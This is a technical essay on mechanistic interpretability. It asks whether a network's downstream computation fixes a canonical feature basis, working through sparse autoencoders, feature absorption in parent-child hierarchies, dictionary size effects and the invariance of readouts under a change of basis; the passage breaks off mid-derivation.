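# Whether a Network's Downstream Computation Singles Out a Canonical Feature Basis

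## Features, sparse dictionaries and what a canonical basis would be

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its output. Developers design the training process, but training sets the weights (often billions of numbers), and nobody decides what each weight does. To explain such a network, researchers have to divide it into parts, work out what each part does, and check the account against the network's behaviour. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report broad agreement that the first step is still a central problem, because the field has no accepted way to find a network's proper units. One proposal is to choose the units based on how later layers use the outputs of earlier ones.

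### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector $h$, for each token. In a fairly small model of 200 million parameters, the list may have 1,280 entries.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers communicate through a running sum called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and MLP layers are banks of neurons that work on one token at a time. Each head and MLP layer takes the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back. A vector $h$ taken partway through the stream therefore mixes the contributions of everything before it, and every later component can use it. Any later component that takes $h$ as input is a reader of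 $h$.

There is little reason to expect the individual entries of $h$ to mean anything in the residual stream, even though they might look like the natural parts. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that components read from the stream and write to it through matrices. One could therefore transform the whole stream by any invertible matrix, compensate inside the components, and get an identical function with completely different coordinates (a normalisation step complicates this slightly). Trained models still put unusually large values in a few coordinates. The paper's experiments provisionally suggest that this is a side effect of the training algorithm, since transformers perform just as well with a randomly rotated stream.

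Neurons inside an MLP layer are a better candidate for a canonical basis. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so the network's behaviour depends on which directions the neurons correspond to. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from a different unit, the feature, and identify each feature with a direction in activation space instead of a single coordinate. An activation vector is then a weighted sum

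$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and the number $f_i$ says how strongly that feature is present. The familiar evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction of their own.

The term "feature" is harder to define than the formula suggests. If it covers any function of the input, it excludes nothing. Restricting it to properties that people understand would rule out, say, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered and chemists had not. Elhage and colleagues loosely define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. All three attempts start from the intuition that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat plus car"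 and "cat minus car" are mixtures of features. Algebraically, the mixtures describe the same plane just as well, so the intuition needs support from some further fact about the data or the network.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that interpretable features sometimes have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. In some models, for example, the days of the week lie around a circle. Researchers still disagree about whether the circle is one feature or a compressed bundle of simpler ones.

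### Superposition

A space with $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, which causes some interference between them.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, which equals $h$ when $h$ is positive and zero otherwise, reads the first feature, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ reads the second. Both readings are correct unless the two features occur together, in which case the features cancel and $h = 0$. This happens with probability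 $p^2$, so at $p = 0.01$ it affects one input in ten thousand, and each reading accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance of its feature. A linear reading never accounts for more than 50 per cent, however rare the features are. The scheme works because the features are sparse (mostly absent) and the readings are nonlinear.

Toy networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were frequent, but when each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

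Superposition also means that $h$ does not uniquely determine its coefficients, even when the feature directions are known. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves $h$ unchanged. The coefficients (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) therefore produce the same $h$, and choosing between them requires an extra rule. In a trained language model, the directions are also unknown.

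### The sparse autoencoder

The usual extra rule is sparsity: prefer the description that uses the fewest active units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, separate from the model under study, that applies this rule. Researchers collect many activation vectors from one place in the model and train the SAE to reproduce them. Its first half, the encoder, computes the values of $m$ units:

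$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ a vector of learned offsets, and $\sigma$ a function such as ReLU that sets many of the values to exactly zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(h) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

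$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(h)).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $S$ is often the sum of the unit values. A larger $\lambda$ favors fewer or smaller values but allows more error. Designers usually fix every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values. The L0 of the dictionary is the average number of active units per token.

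The units of an SAE are called latents to leave open whether they match the network's features. A latent is something the SAE learned, while a feature is something the network represents or uses, and nothing in the training objective guarantees that they match. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. One SAE for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million ever fire, and neither number is a count of Claude's features.

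Neither term of the objective depends on anything the network computes after $h$, so an SAE learns only from the activation vectors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Problems also arise when a specific feature never occurs without a general one, even though the general one does occur alone.

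### What "canonical" asks for

A canonical basis would be a dictionary that the network itself fixes uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its elements. Order and scale are exempt because renumbering the latents changes no content, and neither does doubling a latent's value while halving the length of its direction vector. "Basis" is a loose term here, since a basis in linear algebra has exactly as many elements as the space has dimensions, and these dictionaries usually have many more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) require that the units be not only unique but also complete, so that nothing is missing, and atomic, so that none of them breaks down into smaller ones.

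Researchers want a canonical basis because most uses of interpretability depend on the choice of units. A circuit diagram shows which of the chosen units influence which others on some task, so different units can give very different diagrams of the same behaviour in the same network. In an experiment on the small model Pythia-70M that Shi and colleagues review, about 100 SAE latents account for most of the behaviour on subject-verb agreement tasks, while it takes roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Monitoring raises an alarm when a latent fires, so it gives no warning if the latent stays inactive on some of the cases its label covers. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to $h$ to change what the model does. If that direction also carries something else, steering changes that too.

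SAEs alone do not appear to find canonical units. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using SAEs of several sizes (768 to 98,304 latents) that reconstruct the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. To test whether latents were atomic, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into latents such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows only that a direction is close to a sum of other directions. As Shi and colleagues object, the test involves neither activations nor interventions, so the network might still use the Einstein latent's direction as a single unit.

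Evidence on uniqueness is mixed. In a control experiment, Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of the same size from different random starting points, and 94 per cent of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found much less agreement between runs in models where a few enormous activation values push nearly all the variance into a single direction. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second training run. The dominant direction has no unique sparse decomposition, so each run decomposes it differently. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top latents common to both runs rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent.

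Part of the instability has a known cause and a fix. But agreement between runs is only weak evidence that a basis is canonical, because two SAEs trained with the same objective and data can agree on a dictionary simply because it scores well on that objective, whether or not the network computes with it. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all, and suggest that anyone with a practical task try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that works best.

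### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025, Lucius Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai, who both contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, named this gap by separating features *of the activations* from features *of the model*. Features of the activations capture the statistical structure of the vectors at some layer. As a working definition, they suggest the decomposition that describes those vectors in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables the network uses in its own computation. To define these, they suggest drawing a graph of the whole network, with a node for every feature and an arrow wherever one feature helps to compute a later one, and choosing the decomposition that makes this graph as simple as possible, with few arrows and cleanly separate modules.

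The shortest description of a model's activations can include structure that the computation ignores, and it can miss structure that the computation uses. Suppose a model takes in two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and never uses any relation between them, but every pair in the data falls on one intricate curve. The shortest description of the activations will still exploit the curve. Now suppose that ten neurons, each computing a ReLU of some linear function of $x$, combine to approximate $x^2$. Later layers use only one direction in the neurons' ten-dimensional space, and the other nine are by-products of computing it. The activations alone don't distinguish that direction from the others, but the output weights identify it directly, at least in this toy case. In a real layer, thousands of such computations would overlap.

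This is a good argument for looking downstream, but the definition of model features is not yet a method. Applying it requires a criterion for when one graph is simpler than another. Counting the arrows from one layer to the next also requires already knowing the next layer's features, and finding those poses the same problem. The simplest graph may not be unique, either. If two quite different graphs tie for simplest, the network has model features in this sense but no canonical basis.

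A downstream-aware criterion is any rule for choosing latents that uses what later layers do with $h$. The most direct source of this information is the model's output, which one can test by replacing $h$ with $\hat h$, running the rest of the network and comparing the predictions. One can also train a sparse dictionary, called a transcoder, to predict a single layer's output from its input. Derivatives give a local picture, since a layer's Jacobian shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. A rule can also count connections and favour latents that each affect only a few later units. Ablation tests delete a latent's contribution and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. Finally, one can set the activations aside and split the weight matrices into simple components, hoping to find the mechanisms first and then use them to identify the features.

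## What reconstruction and sparsity decide about a parent and its child

A downstream-aware criterion is useful only if it settles something that the plain SAE objective leaves open or gets wrong. One small example shows what that objective does and can also be used to test every other criterion. It has a general feature, "the token starts with L", and a specific feature, "the token is lion". Every "lion" token starts with L, but so do many other tokens. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call such a pair a hierarchy in *A is for Absorption*. The general feature is the parent, the specific one is the child, and the parent is present whenever the child is.

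### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Let the perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $c$ be the directions of the parent and the child. The parent occurs on 20 per cent of tokens, and the child occurs on 5 per cent, only where the parent does. If we ignore all other features, the activation vector $h$ is $p$ on tokens with only the parent, $p + c$ on tokens with both, and zero elsewhere.

The parent-plus-child dictionary has the decoder directions $p$ and $c$. Its encoder reads each feature separately:

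$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot h), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot h).$$

The merged dictionary has the decoder directions $p$ and $p + c$, and its encoder is

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}((p - c) \cdot h), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot h).$$

The $-c$ in the first line keeps the parent latent inactive on child tokens, because $(p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$.

| Tokens | Share | $h$ | Parent-plus-child $(z_1, z_2)$ | Merged $(z_1, z_2)$ |
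|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 15% | $p$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Child | 5% | $p + c$ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Neither | 80% | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. The sparsity term favors the merged dictionary, which has an expected L0 of $0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20$, compared with $0.15 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.25$ for the parent-plus-child dictionary.

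The L1 penalty sums the latent values, so it depends on how the decoder directions are scaled. SAE designers usually fix every decoder direction at length one. The vector $p + c$ has length $\sqrt 2$, so the merged dictionary has to store $(p + c)/\sqrt 2$ and give that latent the value $\sqrt 2$ on child tokens. Its expected L1 penalty is then $0.15 + 0.05\sqrt 2 \approx 0.22$, compared with 0.25 for the parent-plus-child dictionary. This reduction is smaller than the reduction in L0.

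No dictionary of any size can reconstruct these vectors exactly with a lower L1 penalty. If unit-length directions with non-negative values add up to $h$, then by the triangle inequality the values sum to at least the length of $h$, with equality only when a single direction has a non-zero value. The average length of $h$ is about 0.22, which matches the merged dictionary's average L1 penalty, so that dictionary is already at the minimum.

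The first merged latent fires on "lemon", "lamp" and "London", so someone inspecting it will probably label it "starts with L". Its real rule is "starts with L, except lion". This is feature absorption, in which the child latent takes over writing the parent's direction and the parent latent stays silent where the child fires. It requires the encoder and decoder to differ, since the second latent reads $c$ but writes $p + c$. An SAE that had to read and write with the same vectors could not do this, because $p \cdot h$ equals 1 on "lion" and on the other L words, so a latent that reads $p$ cannot fire on the others and stay silent on "lion".

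### Why training moves towards the merged dictionary

A lower cost at the end point doesn't guarantee that training gets there. Chanin and colleagues therefore prove something about the route. They connect the two dictionaries by a path, with a parameter $\delta$ running from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). In the notation of the example, the encoder is

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}((p - \delta c) \cdot h), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot h),$$

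and the decoder directions are $p$ and $c + \delta p$. On a child token, $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the decoder returns $(1 - \delta)p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$. Reconstruction is exact at every point on the path. The latent values sum to $2 - \delta$ on child tokens and to 1 on parent-only tokens, which makes the expected L1 cost

$$0.05\,(2 - \delta) + 0.15 = 0.25 - 0.05\,\delta.$$

Every small step towards the merged dictionary lowers the loss, at a rate equal to the child's frequency. Gradient descent along this path therefore moves towards absorption whenever the child's frequency is above zero.

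The proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer than one, which favors the merged dictionary. The result also holds with unit-length directions, because the values on a child token then sum to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. An L0 penalty behaves differently. Both latents stay active on child tokens until $\delta$ reaches 1, so the average number of active latents stays at 0.25 until then and drops to 0.20 at $\delta = 1$.

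Chanin and colleagues also trained a toy SAE on almost this example. They used four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, one present on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent each, and gave the SAE four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rare features occur only when the common one did, still on 5 per cent of inputs. The SAE learned the merged dictionary for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

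### The missing S in "short"

A puzzle in a real model led to the toy model. Chanin and colleagues wanted to know whether SAE latents track the first letter of a token in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model with a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a given property in the activation vector.

In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a "starts with S" latent. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the token "short", even though the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activated instead.

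The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Deleting its contribution reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than deleting any other latent's. When the researchers first removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect. The child latent therefore included a component along the parent's direction, and the model used that component for spelling. Using a metric based on such ablations, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

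Absorption is harder to repair than the more benign kinds of feature splitting. In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". A user who finds both can recover the whole "starts with L" feature. With absorption, the missing cases are scattered over latents for particular words, and a list of the tokens on which the parent latent fires does not show which words are missing. In the toy SAE, the parent latent's encoder had a negative component along the child's direction, like the $-c$ in the merged encoder above. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry between encoder and decoder might help to detect absorption, although it may have other causes.

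### When the two strengths vary

In the example, each feature is either absent or present at strength one. Suppose instead that the parent has strength $a$ and the child has strength $b$, which vary independently, so that $h = a\,p + b\,c$ on child tokens. The parent-plus-child dictionary still reconstructs $h$ exactly, with $z_1 = a$ and $z_2 = b$. The merged latent can only produce multiples of $p + c$, and even the best multiple leaves a squared error of $(a - b)^2/2$.

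Reconstruction now favours the parent-plus-child dictionary, so the size of the sparsity penalty determines which dictionary has the lower total loss. If $a$ and $b$ both have mean 1 and variance $s^2$, and an ideal encoder always finds the best multiple, the merged dictionary's reconstruction error averages $s^2$ per child token. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, merging reduces the penalty on each of those tokens by $\lambda$. The merged dictionary therefore has the lower total loss only when $\lambda > s^2$.

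On a child token, a real encoder can also leave the parent latent weakly active. The merged encoder from the example gives this latent the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. If the parent is stronger than the child, the latent adds exactly the missing amount of $p$, but if the parent is weaker, the latent is zero and an error remains. Chanin and colleagues observed this pattern, which they call partial absorption, when they let the parent's strength vary slightly in their toy model. With both features at strength 1.0, the parent latent's value was only 0.22. It fell to 0.12 with the parent at 0.90 and to zero with the parent at 0.75.

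The nesting doesn't have to be perfect either. In another toy run, 5 per cent of the child's occurrences came without the parent. The parent latent was 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.67 when the child occurred with it.

### Optimal dictionaries and trained ones

The proof by Chanin and colleagues compares dictionaries along a single path. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the latents must meet at any local optimum of the L1 objective, whatever the data. One condition compares the angle between two decoder directions with the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off. In the parent-plus-child dictionary, the child latent is always zero while the parent latent is off, so the condition fails at every angle except zero, where the two latents would be identical. Some small change to the dictionary therefore always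 lowers the loss. The merged pair meets the condition because each of its latents still covers its full range while the other is off.

Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no nested pairs on the training data. The same SAE did have nested pairs on text unlike its training data, such as code or French Wikipedia. On French Wikipedia, one latent fired every time a certain grammatical latent fired, and also on many other tokens. The SAE's objective would thus prevent nested latents on the training data anyway, so their absence there is not evidence that the network itself lacks hierarchies.

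Dorrell shows that even when the dictionary is too small to include the child, the parent latent tilts towards the child's direction. In the example, with a single latent and a negligible penalty, the best direction is about 17 degrees from $p$, towards $c$.

The classical uniqueness theorem for sparse descriptions does not distinguish between the dictionaries $\{p, c\}$ and $\{p, p + c\}$, because it takes the dictionary as given. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the standard condition, which uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no vector has two different descriptions with $m$ or fewer active latents. Both pairs of directions are linearly independent, so both dictionaries have unique coefficients. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features,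 points out that whether the data also fix the dictionary depends on how the coefficients arise. This is a difficulty here, because the child's coefficient is never positive without the parent's.

The dictionary that training finds also differs from the best one. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a theorem from a research agenda by Lionel Levine that the optimal dictionary for two nested features is the merged one, with one direction on the parent and one on the normalised sum. Plascencia trained SAEs on 256 artificial features packed into 64 dimensions, varying the share of features in parent-child pairs from none to all. In 3,500 runs, no SAE recovered the full set of true features, and none contained a latent that met the definition of a merge.

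Plascencia instead found a diffuse solution. In the 200 runs that followed the original protocol, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features, and most features had no close match. This doesn't refute absorption, which appears in simpler toy models and in language models. The experiment used a basic L1 SAE, strict thresholds and crowded data, with up to eight features active at once on average. But it shows that we still need to inspect the trained dictionary even when we have a theorem about the optimum.

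### Several children at once

When several children of one parent are active together, another option is to drop the children and keep only what they share. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this gives the lowest loss. They also call this "absorption", although the children disappear into the parent's direction, whereas in the "short" case the parent disappears into the child's latent.

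In their model, the parent has direction $v$ and child $i$ has direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The vectors $r_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. With $k$ children active, the activation vector is $k\,v$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of their $r_i$. A latent for each child reconstructs this exactly and costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per active latent. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent alone is therefore at least as cheap when

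$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

For two active children the boundary is $2\alpha^2$, and it falls towards $\alpha^2$ as the number of active children $k$ grows. For one active child there is no boundary, because both options use a single latent and the child's own latent reconstructs better. The "lion" example has only one active child, since a token is never both "lion" and "lemon".

Each child latent in Zhang and colleagues' model contains the parent's direction, so their "child coding" is the merged dictionary with more children. The counterpart of the parent-plus-child dictionary would have one latent for $v$ and one for each $r_i$. It reconstructs exactly but always needs one more active latent than the merged version. Zhang and colleagues also consider keeping the parent and only some of the $r_i$, but this never has a lower loss than both of the other options at the same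 sparsity penalty. Within this model, the parent-plus-child dictionary therefore never has the lowest loss. The model leaves out tokens on which the parent occurs alone, which matter in the "lion" example.

The boundary matched all 30 synthetic settings to within 15 per cent. But that check compares the losses of the same two strategies on sampled data, so it tests the algebra more than it tests SAEs. Trained SAEs switched where predicted in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's differences.

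The evidence from a language model is less direct. In SAEs for Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues took families of nouns (a category and its members) and measured how much better the decoder directions matched the parent than its children. Families with a higher predicted boundary should show a smaller gap. On held-out families, the correlation between the two, corrected for family size, was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. But their preregistered measure gave +0.41, the wrong sign, which they traced to a family-size effect. They developed the successful measure afterwards and froze it before scoring the held-out families. They also found that adding either the parent or the child direction to the residual stream raised the model's score for the parent category by the same amount, so this intervention gives no reason to prefer one direction over the other.

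### Larger dictionaries

The sparsity argument suggests that a larger dictionary would not keep an unbroken "starts with L" latent alongside a "lion" latent, because spare latents make merging easier. In an example from Leask and colleagues with three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to describe a coloured shape. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Colour and shape are independent here, so neither is the other's child, but sparsity still favours a "blue square" latent once the dictionary has space for it.

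Dorrell points out that a wide enough dictionary has an optimum with a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data. The "lion" example has only two directions, $p$ and $p + c$, so two latents suffice. If the strengths vary independently, almost every child token has its own direction, so a larger dictionary can keep splitting the child tokens among more latents.

Leask and colleagues showed both effects of size with SAE stitching, their method of moving latents between dictionaries. They applied it to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B. They classed a latent in a larger SAE as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 (for GPT-2) or 0.4 (for Gemma) with every decoder direction in a smaller SAE. They chose both thresholds after exploratory analysis. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest,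 including one for the phrase "make sure".

Leask and colleagues called the remaining latents reconstruction latents. Adding one of these to the smaller SAE tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. They therefore swapped groups of similar latents instead, which on average reduced both the error and the L0. By adding the novel latents and swapping the others, they moved in steps from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288. Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

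The second SAE, which split the "Einstein" latent, is called a meta-SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 decoder directions and used about four per direction. To check whether the meta-latents were meaningful, a language model was given descriptions of the ones that made up a latent and had to pick that latent out of five. It succeeded on 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20 per cent.

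The pieces of the "Einstein" latent include one for words that start with a capital E, and a rugby latent has a piece for words that start with R. These look like first-letter parents inside the latents of their children, much as with "short". But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest could include content specific to Einstein or rugby, the counterpart of $c$ in $p + c$.

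The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from that SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that SAEs of different sizes don't converge on a canonical set of units, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones combine them. They tested only two language models and no very large SAEs. They also acknowledge that neither stitching nor meta-SAEs can identify the canonical units, if there are any.

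## What a change of basis leaves unchanged, and what nonlinear layers fix

Activation statistics do not settle whether the network uses the parent-plus-child dictionary or the merged one. Linear algebra also limits what we can learn from later layers, in two ways. First, two networks can have different activation vectors and still behave identically. Second, within a single network, the same activation vector can be described in many ways, and later layers receive only the vector. People use "change of basis" for both cases, but the two have different consequences for a dictionary.

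### Different activations, same behaviour

Suppose a later component reads $h$ through the weighted sum $r^\top h$, where $r$ is its vector of weights. Take any invertible matrix $A$. Replace every activation vector with $h' = Ah$ and every reader's weights with $r' = A^{-\top} r$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. Then

$$r'^\top h' = (A^{-\top} r)^\top (A h) = r^\top A^{-1} A\, h = r^\top h.$$

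A change of basis doesn't alter the value of any readout. Neurons and attention heads apply their nonlinear steps only after such a readout, so everything they compute is also unchanged.

In the "lion" example, let $p = (1, 0)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, with one reader for "starts with L" and one for "lion". The matrix $A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ gives the following equivalent network.

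| | Original network | Transformed network |
|---|---|---|
| Parent direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Child direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| $h$ on "lion" | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Weights of the "starts with L" reader | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Weights of the "lion" reader | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| The two readouts on "lion" | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The angle between the parent and child directions has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees, and the child direction's length has grown from 1 to $\sqrt 2$. So what the network does doesn't determine angles and lengths in activation space.

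SAEs are still sensitive to them. With the same token frequencies as before, merging lowers the L1 penalty in the transformed network only from 0.271 to 0.262. This reduction is less than a third of that in the original network, even though the two networks give the same outputs on every input.

A network can also write a feature in a very different direction from the one it reads. A matrix that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x,\, y + 10x)$ moves the parent's direction to $(1, 10)$ and leaves the weights of its reader at $(1, 0)$. The two are now 84 degrees apart, but their dot product is still 1. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, in general, the two directions for one feature can be almost perpendicular, and different features can have almost the same written direction. Neither can happen if all these vectors have lengths close to 1, but the written direction in the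 example has a length of about 10.

### How much the output layer determines

The last layer of a language model is the simplest reader. It stores a vector $\gamma(y)$, the unembedding vector, for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. If $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation vector for a text $x$, the probability of the next token is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}.$$

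This formula is called the softmax. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that replacing $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y) + \beta$ and $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$ doesn't change any probability. The matrices cancel as before. The constant vector $\beta$ adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't affect the softmax's output. Since the training objective depends only on the probabilities, it has the same value for every choice of $A$.

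So the output leaves at least this much freedom. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that, under a mild condition, it leaves no more. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to every token after every text. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the denominators cancel in the ratio of their probabilities, so taking logarithms gives

$$(\gamma'(a) - \gamma'(b))^\top \lambda'(x) = (\gamma(a) - \gamma(b))^\top \lambda(x).$$

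Let $M$ be the number of entries in $\lambda(x)$. Collect $M$ such differences as the columns of two matrices, $L'$ for the first model and $L$ for the second. Then $L'^\top \lambda'(x) = L^\top \lambda(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$\lambda'(x) = (L L'^{-1})^\top \lambda(x).$$

The same matrix converts one model's final activations into the other's for every text if the vocabulary supplies $M$ linearly independent differences, which takes at least $M + 1$ tokens. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 entries, so it has more than enough tokens to meet that minimum. Roeder and colleagues list BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models their theorem covers.

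Real models never produce exactly the same probabilities, but in experiments, the representations of separately trained models came closer to being linear transformations of each other with more data, larger networks and longer training. For word-embedding models with two-dimensional representations, a single fitted matrix mapped one model's plot onto the other's.

This property, linear identifiability, is much weaker than a canonical basis, because $A$ can mix all the directions instead of only reordering and rescaling them. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) adds that the theorem relates two learned representations to each other. It does not relate either of them to the true variables behind the data, which is the usual goal in identifiability theory.

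An arbitrary $A$ does preserve sums and parallel directions. If the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman" in one model, it is parallel in every equivalent model. But these relations don't determine which of the two dictionaries for the parent and its child to use, because $A$ maps $p$, $c$ and $p + c$ to $Ap$, $Ac$ and $Ap + Ac$. Each dictionary therefore has an exact counterpart in the transformed network.

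### Rotations of the residual stream

In the middle of a transformer, normalisation restricts which changes of basis leave the network's function unchanged. Many recent models divide $h$ by the root mean square of its entries before each attention or MLP layer. A general matrix $A$ changes the length of $h$ and therefore the result of this division. A rotation preserves length, so the rotated network computes exactly the same function if we first move the normalisation step's learned per-coordinate scales into the matrices that follow it.

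*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the freedom to rotate the stream. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Croci and colleagues, 2024) uses this freedom to compress networks by rotating the stream so that a few coordinates carry most of the variance, then deleting the coordinates that carry the least.

If we rotate a network's activations and every encoder and decoder direction of its SAE together, the latent values, reconstruction error and vector lengths all stay the same, so an SAE for the original network has an equally good counterpart for the rotated one. Only the individual coordinates lose their meaning. Shi and colleagues note that a rotation can make every neuron polysemantic while the feature directions remain perpendicular. The ambiguity between the parent-plus-child and merged dictionaries has a different source, and fixing the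 network's coordinates does not remove it.

### One activation, described twice

Now keep the network as it is and change only the description. Let $F$ be any function of the activation vector: a neuron, an attention layer, the whole rest of the network, or the loss on its predictions. Suppose two dictionaries with decoder matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ give the same reconstruction $\hat h$ of every activation vector, so that $D_1 z_1 = \hat h = D_2 z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their latent values. Then

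$$F(D_1 z_1) = F(\hat h) = F(D_2 z_2).$$

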